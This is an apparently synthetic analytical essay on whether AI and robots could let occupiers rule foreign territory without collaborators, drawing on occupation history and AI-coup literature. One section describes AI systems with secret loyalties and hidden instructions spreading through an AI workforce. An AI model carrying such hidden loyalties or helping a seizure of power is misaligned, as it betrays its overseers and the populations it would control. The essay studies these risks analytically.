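# Could AI administration and robotic enforcement replace collaborators and garrisons in conquered territory?

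## What occupiers have needed people for

Military occupation is the control of foreign territory by an outside military power, whether or not that power claims the land as its own. An occupier that declares the territory part of its own state has annexed it. Other states often respond with non-recognition, a refusal to treat the annexation as lawful. With or without annexation, occupiers have always needed people. They keep control of the territory with a garrison, made up of their own soldiers and police stationed there. Collaborators, who are members of the occupied population working for the occupier, do much of the remaining work, including staffing offices, patrolling streets and informing on their neighbours. Some collaborate out of conviction, others for gain, under pressure or for lack of other work.

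Dependence on garrisons and collaborators has limited what conquerors can do. Garrisons cost money, and their soldiers can be killed. Collaborators can quit, work slowly or change sides. Some scholars now argue that artificial intelligence and robots could do enough of the work for a dominant power to rule a foreign population without its cooperation. Judging that argument requires some idea of what the work is and how many people it has taken.

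The regulations annexed to the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) define territory as occupied once a hostile army has actually established its authority there, and only as far as that authority reaches. The army need not be on every street. In a 2024 ruling discussed in the legal journal JUSTICE, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held that the decisive test is whether the occupier has established authority and can exercise it, so troops do not have to be present at all times. An occupier therefore cannot shed its legal duties simply by replacing soldiers with other means of control.

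### The tasks of an occupier

An occupier has six tasks: holding ground, finding opponents, arresting and punishing them, running services and records, collecting taxes, and keeping production going.

Holding ground means guarding towns, roads, ports and borders so that rival forces cannot take them and the occupier's staff can move about. Most of it is dull work at checkpoints and on patrol.

Finding opponents is harder, because a resister out of uniform looks like everyone else. Neighbours, local police and the clerks who keep the registers are the ones who know who hid a rifle or carried a message. The 1907 regulations forbid an occupier to force inhabitants to give information about the other side's army. Occupiers have often ignored such limits, but even when they coerce informers, they still depend on people who know things the garrison does not.

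Arrest and punishment take guards, cells and courts, and they also depend on that knowledge. Selective punishment falls on people for what they did, while indiscriminate punishment falls on whoever lives near the guilty or resembles them, as when an army burns the village closest to an ambush. People who stay out of the resistance can expect to be left alone if punishment is selective. If it is indiscriminate, staying out doesn't protect them, and joining the resistance may even offer some protection. An occupier without informers may have the force to punish but lack the information to do it selectively. The 1907 regulations also prohibit general penalties on a population for the acts of individuals.

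Services and records cover water, hospitals, schools, identity papers, land registers and much else. Under the regulations, an occupier must restore public order as far as it can and respect existing law unless absolutely prevented. Kneece, in *Force Sizing For Stability Operations*, quotes the American military's definition of stability operations, which includes security, essential government services, emergency repairs and relief. Few occupiers have had enough staff for all that. The political scientist David Edelstein (2004) recounts in *Occupational Hazards* that the Americans knew so little of Japan's language and culture after 1945 that they relied heavily on its existing bureaucracy. They barred about 200,000 Japanese from public office and governed through the officials who remained.

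Occupiers can rule indirectly, through local officials. In their zone of Germany, the Americans instead chose direct rule, and filled significant posts that Nazi party members had held with their own people until they could train acceptable Germans. An occupier that rules directly doesn't have to rely on officials of doubtful loyalty, but it needs a much larger staff of its own. Indirect rule requires fewer staff, but it can produce a government that nobody respects. Smedley Butler, a marine officer who helped run the American occupation of Haiti, described an election in which the organisers found 400 people willing to vote for their candidate, announced the opening of the polls five minutes beforehand, and closed them about two hours later, when the 400 had voted.

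Taxes and production pay for the rest. Extraction is what the occupier takes from the territory in money, goods, labour or resources. The regulations require an occupier that collects the existing taxes to follow the existing rules of assessment as far as possible and to pay for the administration as the previous government did. The sums can be large. Edelstein notes that Japan paid twice as much in occupation costs as it received in American aid. Production ties the occupier most closely to the population, since a mine or a railway needs workers every day.

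### How many soldiers and police

The usual measure of manpower is the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. An older measure was the ratio of government troops to guerrillas, typically put at ten or twelve to one. Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer writing about Malaya in 1966, called this "a dangerous illusion". James Quinlivan took up the objection in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He argued that most of the force in such a campaign protects inhabitants and cuts off any support they might give insurgents, rather than chasing guerrillas, and that the amount of this work depends on how many inhabitants there are, even if few of them fight.

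Quinlivan, an analyst at the research institute RAND, then compared past operations. Ordinary policing in the United States used 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 people. The constabulary in the American zone of Germany had almost the same ratio, one constable for every 450 Germans, and he judged it entirely adequate for keeping order and controlling the black market. The ratios in more violent or unsettled places varied widely.

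| Operation | Soldiers and police | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952–53 | over 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
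| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

Malaya and Northern Ireland are the best-known basis for the rule of thumb of about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, which the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeated as a commonly accepted minimum. Quinlivan had been more careful, calling his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noting that the forces in them had not always won. Several of the cases were also not occupations. India was policing one of its own states, and Britain was policing part of the United Kingdom.

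The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in *Security Studies* in 2011, using 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant in the area of operations tended to be more successful, but he found no support for 20 per 1,000 as a threshold between failure and success. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reviewed several studies and found broad agreement that more manpower goes with better outcomes, but no settled answer on how many troops are enough. The US Army has no formal method for working out the number, according to The Dupuy Institute's *How Many Troops Are Needed To Defeat An Insurgency?*. The figure of 20 is best read as an indication of the scale of a demanding campaign.

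On that reading, a territory of 6 million people needs 120,000 soldiers and police, or 20 for every 1,000 people. Quinlivan's totals include local police as well as foreign troops, so the occupier need not supply them all. In Malaya, 29,800 regular police officers and 41,300 special constables served alongside close to 40,000 soldiers, some of whom belonged to the Malay Regiment. Police thus made up about 64 per cent of the force. If local police supply the same share in the territory of 6 million, they number about 77,000 and the occupier has to find only 43,000, rather than the full 120,000 it would need if no local people would serve.

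The true gap is wider, because soldiers go home between tours. If an army keeps a fraction *f* of its troops in the territory on tours of *t* months, each soldier has *t* × (1/*f* − 1) months between tours. With six-month tours, that is 24 months if a fifth of the army is deployed but only 12 if a third is, which Quinlivan thought would damage training and soldiers' willingness to stay in the army. At those rates, a garrison of 120,000 needs an army of 360,000 to 600,000, and one of 43,000 needs about 130,000 to 215,000. For every 10,000 local police who desert, the occupier therefore needs 30,000 to 50,000 more soldiers in its army, assuming that one foreign soldier can replace one local officer.

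Occupiers have usually needed local recruits. In a dissertation on civilian defence forces, the lightly armed units that governments raise from villagers to fight insurgents, Goran Peić argues that such recruits are cheap, know the area and have propaganda value. In his data on insurgencies between 1945 and 2006, governments that used these units were 53 per cent more likely to win. Some of that advantage probably reflects support the governments already had, since an unpopular ruler finds fewer volunteers. A high ratio of security forces to population may likewise reflect the population's cooperation as much as the ruler's strength. Malaya, which had 71,000 police and another 210,000 people in a part-time Home Guard, seems to have had both.

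### How often occupations succeed

An occupation with enough people can still fail. Edelstein compared 24 occupations since 1815 and judged seven successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. He counted an occupation as a success only if the occupier's interests stayed secure long after it ended, and if the gains justified the money spent, the lives lost, the interests neglected elsewhere and the new rivalries created.

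He also defines occupation more narrowly than usual, as temporary control by a state that claims no permanent sovereignty and intends to leave. This excludes annexations and colonies, as well as German rule in wartime France, which Germany meant to keep controlling.

Edelstein argues that occupations usually need years to work, but the longer they last, the more nationalist resistance they provoke and the more impatient the occupier's own public becomes. He found three conditions that give occupiers more time. The first is a population that accepts it needs help, typically after a devastating war. Five of the seven occupations with that condition succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen where people wanted no help failed. The second is an outside threat that occupier and occupied both fear. Of the seven occupations with such a threat, six succeeded and one had a mixed result. The third is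 a believable promise to leave. Of the twelve occupations without one, none succeeded and ten failed outright.

The pattern for outside threats is the most striking, but all seven of those cases date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when fear of the Soviet Union made Germans and Japanese readier to accept American troops. Edelstein had too few cases to run the usual tests of statistical significance, and he concedes that his verdicts are "inherently subjective". He found no clear advantage for either direct or indirect rule. More ambitious occupations seemed to do better. Nine of seventeen that tried to rebuild a country's politics and economy had at least mixed success, compared with two of seven that had narrower security aims.

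The finding about promises depends partly on how Edelstein defines success, so it is less discouraging than it looks for a ruler who means to stay and therefore has none to make. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, declared nearly 120 times over the next 25 years that it would leave, and finally left in 1954. Edelstein counts this as a failure because the occupation was long and costly and fed Egyptian nationalism. The historian Niall Ferguson calls it a success because Britain kept safe passage through the Suez Canal. Ferguson's standard is more relevant to a ruler who wants to hold a territory indefinitely. Britain's garrison started at 30,000 and later fell below 10,000, or about one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants in a country of roughly ten million people around 1900. A force that small was enough for as long as it was because Egyptians staffed so much of the government.

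## The argument that machines could take over these jobs

Britain could hold Egypt with a small garrison because Egyptians did most of the governing. If machines did that work instead, an occupier might keep its garrison small without local help. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in a 2018 slide deck, *Democracy and Robots*, that military automation can lower the cost of occupation much as it lowers casualties in battle. He suggested that a "second colonial era" might follow, in which technologically advanced societies dominate those that cannot protect themselves from military robots.

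### Make, buy or take

A state that wants oil can make a substitute at home, buy oil abroad or seize an oilfield. Gartzke expects it to seize the oilfield whenever doing so is cheap. Seizing territory has become less attractive in modern times because labour, including soldiers' labour, has grown more expensive and the territory has become less valuable to rich economies. He thinks these trends encouraged decolonisation and that automation will reverse most of them.

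In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) likens an army to a factory, which combines labour with capital. Tanks, artillery and aircraft have replaced many soldiers, but armies still needed human judgement on the battlefield, which limited how many soldiers machines could replace, especially in occupation. "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control," he remarks. Powerful countries found it more efficient to let local dictators govern poorer ones. Gartzke argues that machines capable of judgement would change that, since cheap automated ground vehicles could patrol and do the other routine work of an occupation. Operators might even "dial in" from another country. He notes that Israel was already patrolling its borders with remotely controlled systems.

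The slides also indicate which places are at risk. Gartzke expects strategy to matter more often than plunder. A powerful state could topple a noncompliant government and occupy its territory, as the United States did in Iraq, but with more patience because staying would be cheap. Some places might also become so cheap to govern that a state would rather take their goods than trade for them.

However, occupation must leave a state better off than trade would, not just cover its costs. Suppose that buying a territory's goods leaves a state 10 units better off each year, while occupying it would yield 30 units and cost 40, so the state buys. If machines cut the cost to 15, occupation brings a gain of 15 and becomes the better choice. But if the inhabitants respond by working less and the yield falls to 20, the gain is only 5, and buying is better again.

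Whether the inhabitants can do this depends on Gartzke's distinction between conquest and coercion. Conquest takes things or subjugates people without needing anyone's consent, while coercion uses threats or harm to make people do something, so they still decide whether to comply. A mugger who demands a wallet is coercing the victim, but one who knocks the victim out and takes it is engaged in conquest.

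Occupations involve both conquest and coercion. Guarding a port is close to pure conquest, and a robot could do it whatever the inhabitants decided. But an occupier has to coerce or pay dockers to unload ships, shopkeepers to declare their income and neighbours to name a gunman. Machines can make the threats more credible, but the people threatened can still work slowly or lie. The occupier avoids this only if machines also unload the ships and keep the accounts. Replacing the garrison is therefore a much smaller achievement than replacing the population's work, and Gartzke's examples of patrols and border guards concern the garrison.

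### Rulers who no longer need followers

Other writers claim more broadly that all rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, and that AI could end this dependence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Heather Roff developed the point in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She started from the theory that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in power. Leaders have to reward these supporters with money, status or favours, and the supporters may still turn on them. Autonomous weapons need no such rewards, so a leader who owned enough of them could intimidate the coalition instead of rewarding it.

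Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out the most detailed version of this argument. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to produce things, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems loyal to one person would do the same work without refusing. Strikes and civil disobedience might lose their effect because the ruler could replace the strikers with machines. Once in power, the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

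Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Police, intelligence officers and soldiers can refuse particular orders, and because they come from the population, a government that does too much harm to their communities risks being overthrown or left undefended. Automation would weaken both restraints. If the government managed to control AI officials, they would not build power bases of their own as human officials do.

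MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that such a regime could last a very long time. Human supporters change their minds, grow old and die, but a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

All three works are mostly about rule at home. Forethought briefly considers the rest of the world, suggesting that if rapid AI progress gave one country extreme dominance, the leaders of a successful coup there might go on to control other countries. But it does not work out how they would govern foreign populations, and much of the reasoning changes in that case.

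### When the population is foreign

The first restraint Kulveit and colleagues describe is already weak in an occupation. A garrison's soldiers come from the occupier's own country, so harm to the inhabitants does not fall on the soldiers' families. The restraint applies mainly to local police and officials, who have to live among the people they control. Rulers have often avoided it by recruiting from one ethnic group to police another, as Britain did in Malaya, where most of the police were Malay and most of the guerrillas were Chinese. In occupied territory, machines would therefore add most to the occupier's freedom by replacing collaborators. Replacing soldiers would mainly save money and lives, although it would also remove the chance that a garrison refuses to fire on a crowd.

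Most governments depend on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to its citizens. An occupier with a large economy at home has always been in roughly that position towards the people it occupies. They cannot bankrupt it by refusing to pay taxes, though they may be able to make the territory worthless to it.

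An occupier can also leave, which a ruler facing revolt at home usually cannot do without losing power. Resisters in occupied territory therefore don't have to defeat the occupier, only make staying more of a burden than it is worth. Machines would lighten that burden, so resisters would have to do more damage before the occupier gave up. This seems to be the strongest part of the case for automated occupation, because it holds even if machines do only some of the work.

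On the other hand, a foreign ruler starts with less knowledge and less cooperation, as the Americans did in Japan. AI can translate documents and search registers, but it still depends on people having kept those registers honestly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. An occupier can expect less compliance than a home government, so its machines would have to do more enforcement to get the same result.

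### Five premises

The argument for automated occupation combines claims about engineering, economics and politics. It needs all five of the following to hold, at least in part:

1. Machines can do the tasks of an occupier.
2. They cost less than the people they replace.
3. They obey the occupier.
4. The occupier's public at home tolerates the result.
5. Other states do not stop it.

Versions of the argument differ in how much work machines must do. Gartzke's requires them to handle patrols and routine duties, while Forethought's assumes they can do almost everything. Replacing soldiers with remote-controlled machines would not necessarily reduce the workforce. If each machine did one soldier's work but had its own operator, the occupier in the earlier example of 6 million inhabitants would still need 120,000 people, though they would be safe at home and would not need long breaks between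 tours. If one operator could supervise ten machines, the occupier would need 12,000 operators, plus mechanics, but the machines would have to act largely on their own.

Costs are harder to judge. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots in hostile territory would also need guarding and repair. The people they replace may also be cheap, since a local constable earns far less than it costs to keep a foreign soldier in the field. Gartzke himself observes that robots have mostly taken over repetitive, precise tasks, while people have kept many unskilled jobs because they cost less than automation. People may likewise be cheaper than robots for staffing checkpoints.

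Obedient machines must work reliably, which automated administration has not always done, and must not refuse orders. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. Such systems would have something like a soldier's conscience, so a government planning an occupation would have little reason to buy them. Rules against coups would not necessarily prevent an automated occupation either. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to assist a seizure of power, but an AI system could follow that rule and still police a foreign town if its own country's law permitted the occupation.

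*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in control, because autonomous systems could pursue military objectives without compassion. Human control would be a modest safeguard for an occupied population, whose main protection may be foreign soldiers' reluctance to carry out brutal orders, since such soldiers have often obeyed them.

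The evidence on casualties and public opinion makes the fourth premise somewhat plausible at first. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a powerful state finds it politically easier to invade a weaker one with a force made up largely of autonomous weapons, because fewer of its own people die. The paper recommends requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield, so that leaders still face the political consequences of casualties. But a public might also oppose an occupation because of its expense or what the machines do to the inhabitants.

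Gartzke assumes targets with less sophisticated militaries, but such countries can have powerful allies. These allies could arm the resistance, cut off trade with the occupier or refuse to recognise an annexation. They might also withhold parts for the occupier's robots. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* draws on the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that military dominance can be unstable when it rests on technology that needs a scarce or controlled resource. An occupier that replaced 100,000 soldiers with robots would depend on suppliers of chips and batteries instead.

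These premises affect one another. Cheap machines make public tolerance more likely, while a foreign embargo could make them expensive. A premise may also hold for some tasks but not others. If robots can guard roads but can't find out who planted a bomb, the occupier will need fewer soldiers but just as many informers.

### How the weaker side might respond

Gartzke expects automated forces to change the targets of resistance rather than end it. Insurgents facing human soldiers can try to kill enough of them to make the other side leave. He gives the example of the Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid, whose forces killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu and persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. Destroying robots has much less effect, because the owner can replace them. With nobody to attack on the battlefield, the weaker side must give up or target the stronger side's leaders, supply lines, allies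 and civilians at home. He therefore predicts more terrorism and bombing. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, later examined how American drones affected escalation and instability in Pakistan.

Gartzke also thinks such attacks could work. A state that sends only machines has shown that it is sensitive to casualties and may not care much about the outcome, so fairly modest losses among its citizens might persuade it to leave. That reasoning is weaker for an occupier with a strong interest in the territory. His account of the Second World War also gives reason for doubt, because Japan's leaders kept preparing to resist invasion while bombing destroyed the country's industry, and in his telling only the two atomic bombs changed their plans. Terrorists can do far less damage than that, and their attacks may make the public angrier and more willing to fight on. They also have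 to reach the homeland, which is easier if the occupier is next door than across an ocean, though a neighboring occupier can also watch the border more closely.

Resisters may refuse to concede. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces without making him leave Kuwait. Gartzke concludes that a side that has lost all its robots can still refuse to concede and start building more. He expects one-sided automated wars to last longer and resolve less, partly because a side that risks only machines struggles to show that it is determined to stay. But refusal did not keep Iraq in Kuwait, because ground forces then drove its army out. An occupier that already holds the land does not need anyone to concede it, though inhabitants can still withhold their work and information.

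Conquered workers have the most power to withhold work when it takes skill. Gartzke says that a knowledge economy "cannot be coerced" and that rulers have to rely on rewards instead. A guard can see whether a labourer has dug a ditch, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer is doing her best. Territories with mines or oilfields would therefore be more tempting to conquer than those whose wealth depends on skilled people. This tendency has large exceptions. Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of Western Europe after 1940. Better AI could help an occupier supervise skilled workers more closely, but it could also do their work itself, and then the occupier would have less reason to want them.

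### Dependence on whoever controls the machines

An occupier without collaborators would still need people to build, program, repair and command its machines. The objection is that automation only shifts the occupier's dependence from collaborators to these people. A few engineers might be able to stop an entire army, which no single group of local policemen could ever do.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from works on rule at home. Forethought warns of secret loyalties, in which a developer builds AI systems that appear to serve their owner but follow someone else. Because an entire AI workforce can derive from a few compromised systems, one hidden instruction could spread very widely. Forethought also considers hackers who disable some military systems and take over others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists foreign enemies, the companies that build the systems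 and officials already in power among those who might seize an automated military. A ruler could therefore have more obedient soldiers but be less sure whom they would obey.

A reader's comment under Roff's post on Duck of Minerva gives a good reply to the objection that riot-control robots need many human operators. There could still be fewer operators than the police they replace. They can work in a few central buildings, where digital records track what they do and a small number of armed loyalists guard them. They are unarmed and less likely than soldiers to risk their lives by rebelling. Controlling a few thousand such people would be much easier than controlling a police force spread across a country. With better AI, the ruler might need even fewer operators.

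The reply deals well with strikes and desertion. It deals less well with sabotage, because one hidden flaw in the software could do more harm than thousands of deserters. Even so, the occupier's dependence on engineers would give the occupied population little protection. Engineers whose machines are used at home may have relatives among the people those machines control, but in an occupation they are more likely to be foreigners who have never visited the territory. They would have much less reason than local police to protect the inhabitants. Rival governments with good hackers and factions within the occupier's own government would probably benefit most from the system's vulnerability to sabotage.

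### Dominance without conquest

A country far ahead in AI might not need to occupy anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explores whether such a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. He calls the piece speculative, notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much, and sets aside the possibility of military intervention by other countries.

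His argument starts from AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice the size has twice the growth rate. If one economy starts out twice as large as another and growing at 2 per cent a year, it will be three times as large after 25 years and six times as large after 40.

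Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely can grow as one large economy. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. It would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which is the obstacle he takes most seriously. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the leading country, and its AI companies would want to sell their services to businesses there. For example, German workers might follow an American AI's instructions to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. If the leader got far enough ahead, it could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, where almost all of the sun's energy goes.

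In Gartzke's terms, this country would be making what it wants instead of taking it, and it would have little reason to govern millions of unwilling foreigners. The exceptions would be territories with scarce minerals, useful locations or rivals that might catch up. The spread of technology also gives a technological leader some reason to seize foreign factories rather than trade with their owners. But the richer and more automated the country became, the less it would need the labour of the people living around those factories. It might then prefer to guard a few valuable sites and leave the rest of the territory ungoverned, which would require far fewer machines than occupying all of it.

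## German-occupied Western Europe, 1940–44: ruling through local officials and firms

Between April and June 1940 Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, which together had more than 60 million inhabitants. It wanted their factories and farms to supply its ongoing war, and it had few administrators to spare. Local officials handled most of the administration, while local firms and workers produced nearly all of the output.

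### A small German staff

Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller's comparative history for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure, *General Introduction Part II*, describes the system in France, Belgium and the Netherlands as "supervisory administration". Germany had neither the personnel nor the money to run these countries directly, so it left daily business to the existing authorities and put its own people above them.

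The form of German rule varied by country. Generals headed military administrations in Belgium and the occupied part of France, while Nazi civilian commissioners ruled the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch and Belgian cabinets fled to London and left their most senior civil servants in charge of the ministries. France kept a government under Marshal Philippe Pétain at Vichy, in the south, which German troops did not occupy until November 1942. Germany set up no formal occupation authority in Denmark. According to a Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, it worked through its diplomats and the Danish Nazi Party.

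Few good figures exist for German administrators. Charlton (2025), in a blog comment that cites no source, says 3,000 Germans administered Norway, and his comparison implies at most about 130 in Denmark, which had a larger population. Such a gap is plausible because Denmark still had its own government, but the numbers need better support. The police figures from EHRI are more reliable, and the table compares them with rounded populations.

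| Country | German police | Population | German police per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 7,400 | 40 million | 0.2 |
| Belgium | about 1,800 | 8.3 million | 0.2 |
| Netherlands | about 4,700 | 8.9 million | 0.5 |

France had about 100,000 police of its own, more than thirteen for every German policeman. That was 2.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to Quinlivan's figure for ordinary policing in the United States. The table leaves out the German army, whose main task in the west was to fight Britain. The army's presence must have discouraged revolt, but soldiers on the coast did not keep registers or know who lived at which address, and nobody can say exactly how much of the army to count as a garrison.

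### Who did the work, and who could refuse

French officials registered the country's Jews in 1940 and 1941, and in July 1942 French police used names and addresses from those files to arrest almost 13,000 people in and around Paris. The national railway company, the SNCF, kept the trains running under German supervision. Most factories stayed with their owners and managers, who filled German orders.

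The Germans depended on local police in persecuting the Jews, but the extent varied by country. About 80,000 Jews from France did not survive. At least 61 per cent of them came into German custody through the regular French police or died in camps run by French authorities. Belgian authorities and police were directly involved in 17 per cent of the deportations from Belgium, and Dutch regular police made 24 per cent of the arrests in the Netherlands.

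Collaborators could also stop cooperating. In September 1942, after protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, Pétain and his minister Pierre Laval suspended large-scale arrests of Jews. The German police could not use any of the thirty trains available to them for October. The following August, Pétain refused to strip Jewish immigrants of their French citizenship. The German police then continued the arrests without the French authorities, but they had too few men, and networks for hiding people had grown by then. About three quarters of the Jews in France survived.

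In the Netherlands, about three quarters of the Jews were killed. The German police chief there had taken control of the Dutch police, and when regular officers became reluctant, he replaced them with units of Dutch Nazis. Written call-up orders, German police and paid informers accounted for most of the deportations. An occupier could therefore carry out mass deportations with limited help from the regular police if it had more police of its own and good records.

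Using software to match registers to cameras and robots to make the arrests would remove the kind of refusal that halted the arrests in France, where the prime minister feared losing support. The system would still need accurate addresses. About half of the Jews who received written call-up orders in Belgium and the Netherlands ignored them, and after the first roundups in Belgium many tried to get false papers or went into hiding.

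### Why officials and firms cooperated

Dutch and Belgian civil servants had orders from their own governments to stay in office and work with the occupier. They also feared that local fascist parties would take their places if they left. The war had cut both countries off from overseas markets, so their economies could keep running only by trading with Germany.

Vichy's leaders wanted as much autonomy as possible in a Europe that they expected Germany to dominate. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes a rough consensus among French politicians that cooperation served the country's long-term interest, and that a peaceful transfer of resources was a lesser evil than a violent one. Later research by the same economists, summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, found that French leaders handed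 over far more money and labour than the armistice required.

Firms had a simpler motive, because Germany paid them, using money it took from France. Germany demanded 400 million francs a day in occupation costs, which the Bank of France credited to a German account. German agencies used these francs to buy French goods. One French official, Arnoult, wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Vichy covered 30 per cent of the payments from taxes, 36 per cent by borrowing and 34 per cent by creating money. To limit inflation, it controlled prices and wages, rationed goods and sold bonds to the public. A manufacturer who sold lorries to the German army thus made an ordinary sale, while taxpayers, savers and consumers bore the loss.

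Germany made the purchases cheaper still by fixing the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about half or more. French negotiators protested that with so many francs the Germans could "buy the whole of France", and at first the Germans could not spend them all.

Cooperation weakened when Germany began to take people as well as goods. In the autumn of 1942 it started drafting French and Belgian men to work in German factories, and organised resistance grew sharply in both countries. Many farmers had been evading controls all along. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, cite an estimate that clandestine production made up 20 to 25 per cent of Dutch farm output, but conclude that this diversion did not greatly hinder the occupiers.

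### What Germany extracted

The French payments were enormous, as figures from Occhino and colleagues show.

| Year | Paid to Germany (billion francs) | Left in France (billion francs) | Total French output (billion francs) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 82 | 337 | 419 | 19% |
| 1941 | 144 | 248 | 392 | 37% |
| 1942 | 157 | 267 | 424 | 37% |
| 1943 | 274 | 219 | 493 | 55% |
| 1944 | 206 | 533 | 739 | 28% |

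Germany held France for only part of 1940 and 1944. Adjusted for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of a full year's pre-war output. The reparations that Germany was realistically expected to pay after the First World War came to 83 per cent of one year's output, and Germany defaulted on them. The shares in the table are somewhat too high, because official output figures miss much of the black market. But the payments exclude what Germany seized, which one estimate puts at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, a third of it military equipment.

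Norway also paid about $320 million a year, according to wartime British figures reported by Time. That was more than $100 per inhabitant, slightly more than France paid per head. According to Scherner and White, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. They attribute these differences among the advanced economies to politics. Funds from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

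### Liberman's case that conquest can pay

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman used this case and four others to argue that ruthless invaders can profit from modern industrial societies. The others are German rule in Belgium and Luxembourg during the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

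Liberman argues that economic development helps a conqueror in several ways. A rich country has more to take. Its people depend on wages and shops for food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and going hungry. Its railways and telephones help the police as well as the resistance. Its firms and officials also have more to lose from disorder, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Liberman blames a lack of ruthlessness where occupiers failed to profit from industrial regions, as in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation.

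He measures success by "cumulativity", the degree to which a conquered economy adds to the conqueror's own. The test is how heavily the occupier can draw on the conquered economy compared with its economy at home:

cumulativity = share of conquered output extracted ÷ share of home output mobilised

If a state puts 60 per cent of its own output into a war and extracts 30 per cent of a conquered country's output, the conquered economy is worth half as much to the war effort as a home economy of the same size, a cumulativity of 50 per cent. At the same rate of mobilisation at home, the French payments of 1942 would give a cumulativity of about 62 per cent. Liberman estimates that, overall, a "surly vassal" is worth about half a committed ally, according to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*.

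Liberman estimates that France supplied roughly half of the income Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, although Germany took a larger share of output from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway. He attributes the wartime fall in production to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, likewise attributes the steady flow of French resources to collaboration by the elite and passive acquiescence by most other people.

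Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of the invasion, sanctions by other states and the strategic value of the territory. He accepts that conquest usually loses money after counting the costs of fighting and foreign retaliation, and asks only whether an occupier that already holds an industrial country can profit from it. That is also the relevant question for automated occupation, because robots that patrol streets don't reduce the cost of a world war.

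### The case that conquest no longer pays

Many scholars had assumed that nationalism made modern countries ungovernable by foreigners. A conqueror would spend heavily on suppressing revolts, while strikes, sabotage and slow work would reduce what it could extract. Liberal theorists added that conquering a trading partner destroys a market for the conqueror's own exports.

Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that Liberman refuted the claim that resistance always makes conquest unprofitable, but questions how far his cases generalize. Liberman's sample includes only occupations in which the invader won and gained enough control to try extracting something. Countries whose people would have resisted most fiercely may never have been conquered. France was easy to defeat and easy to exploit, perhaps for the same reasons, and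 a conquered Britain might have been much harder to govern.

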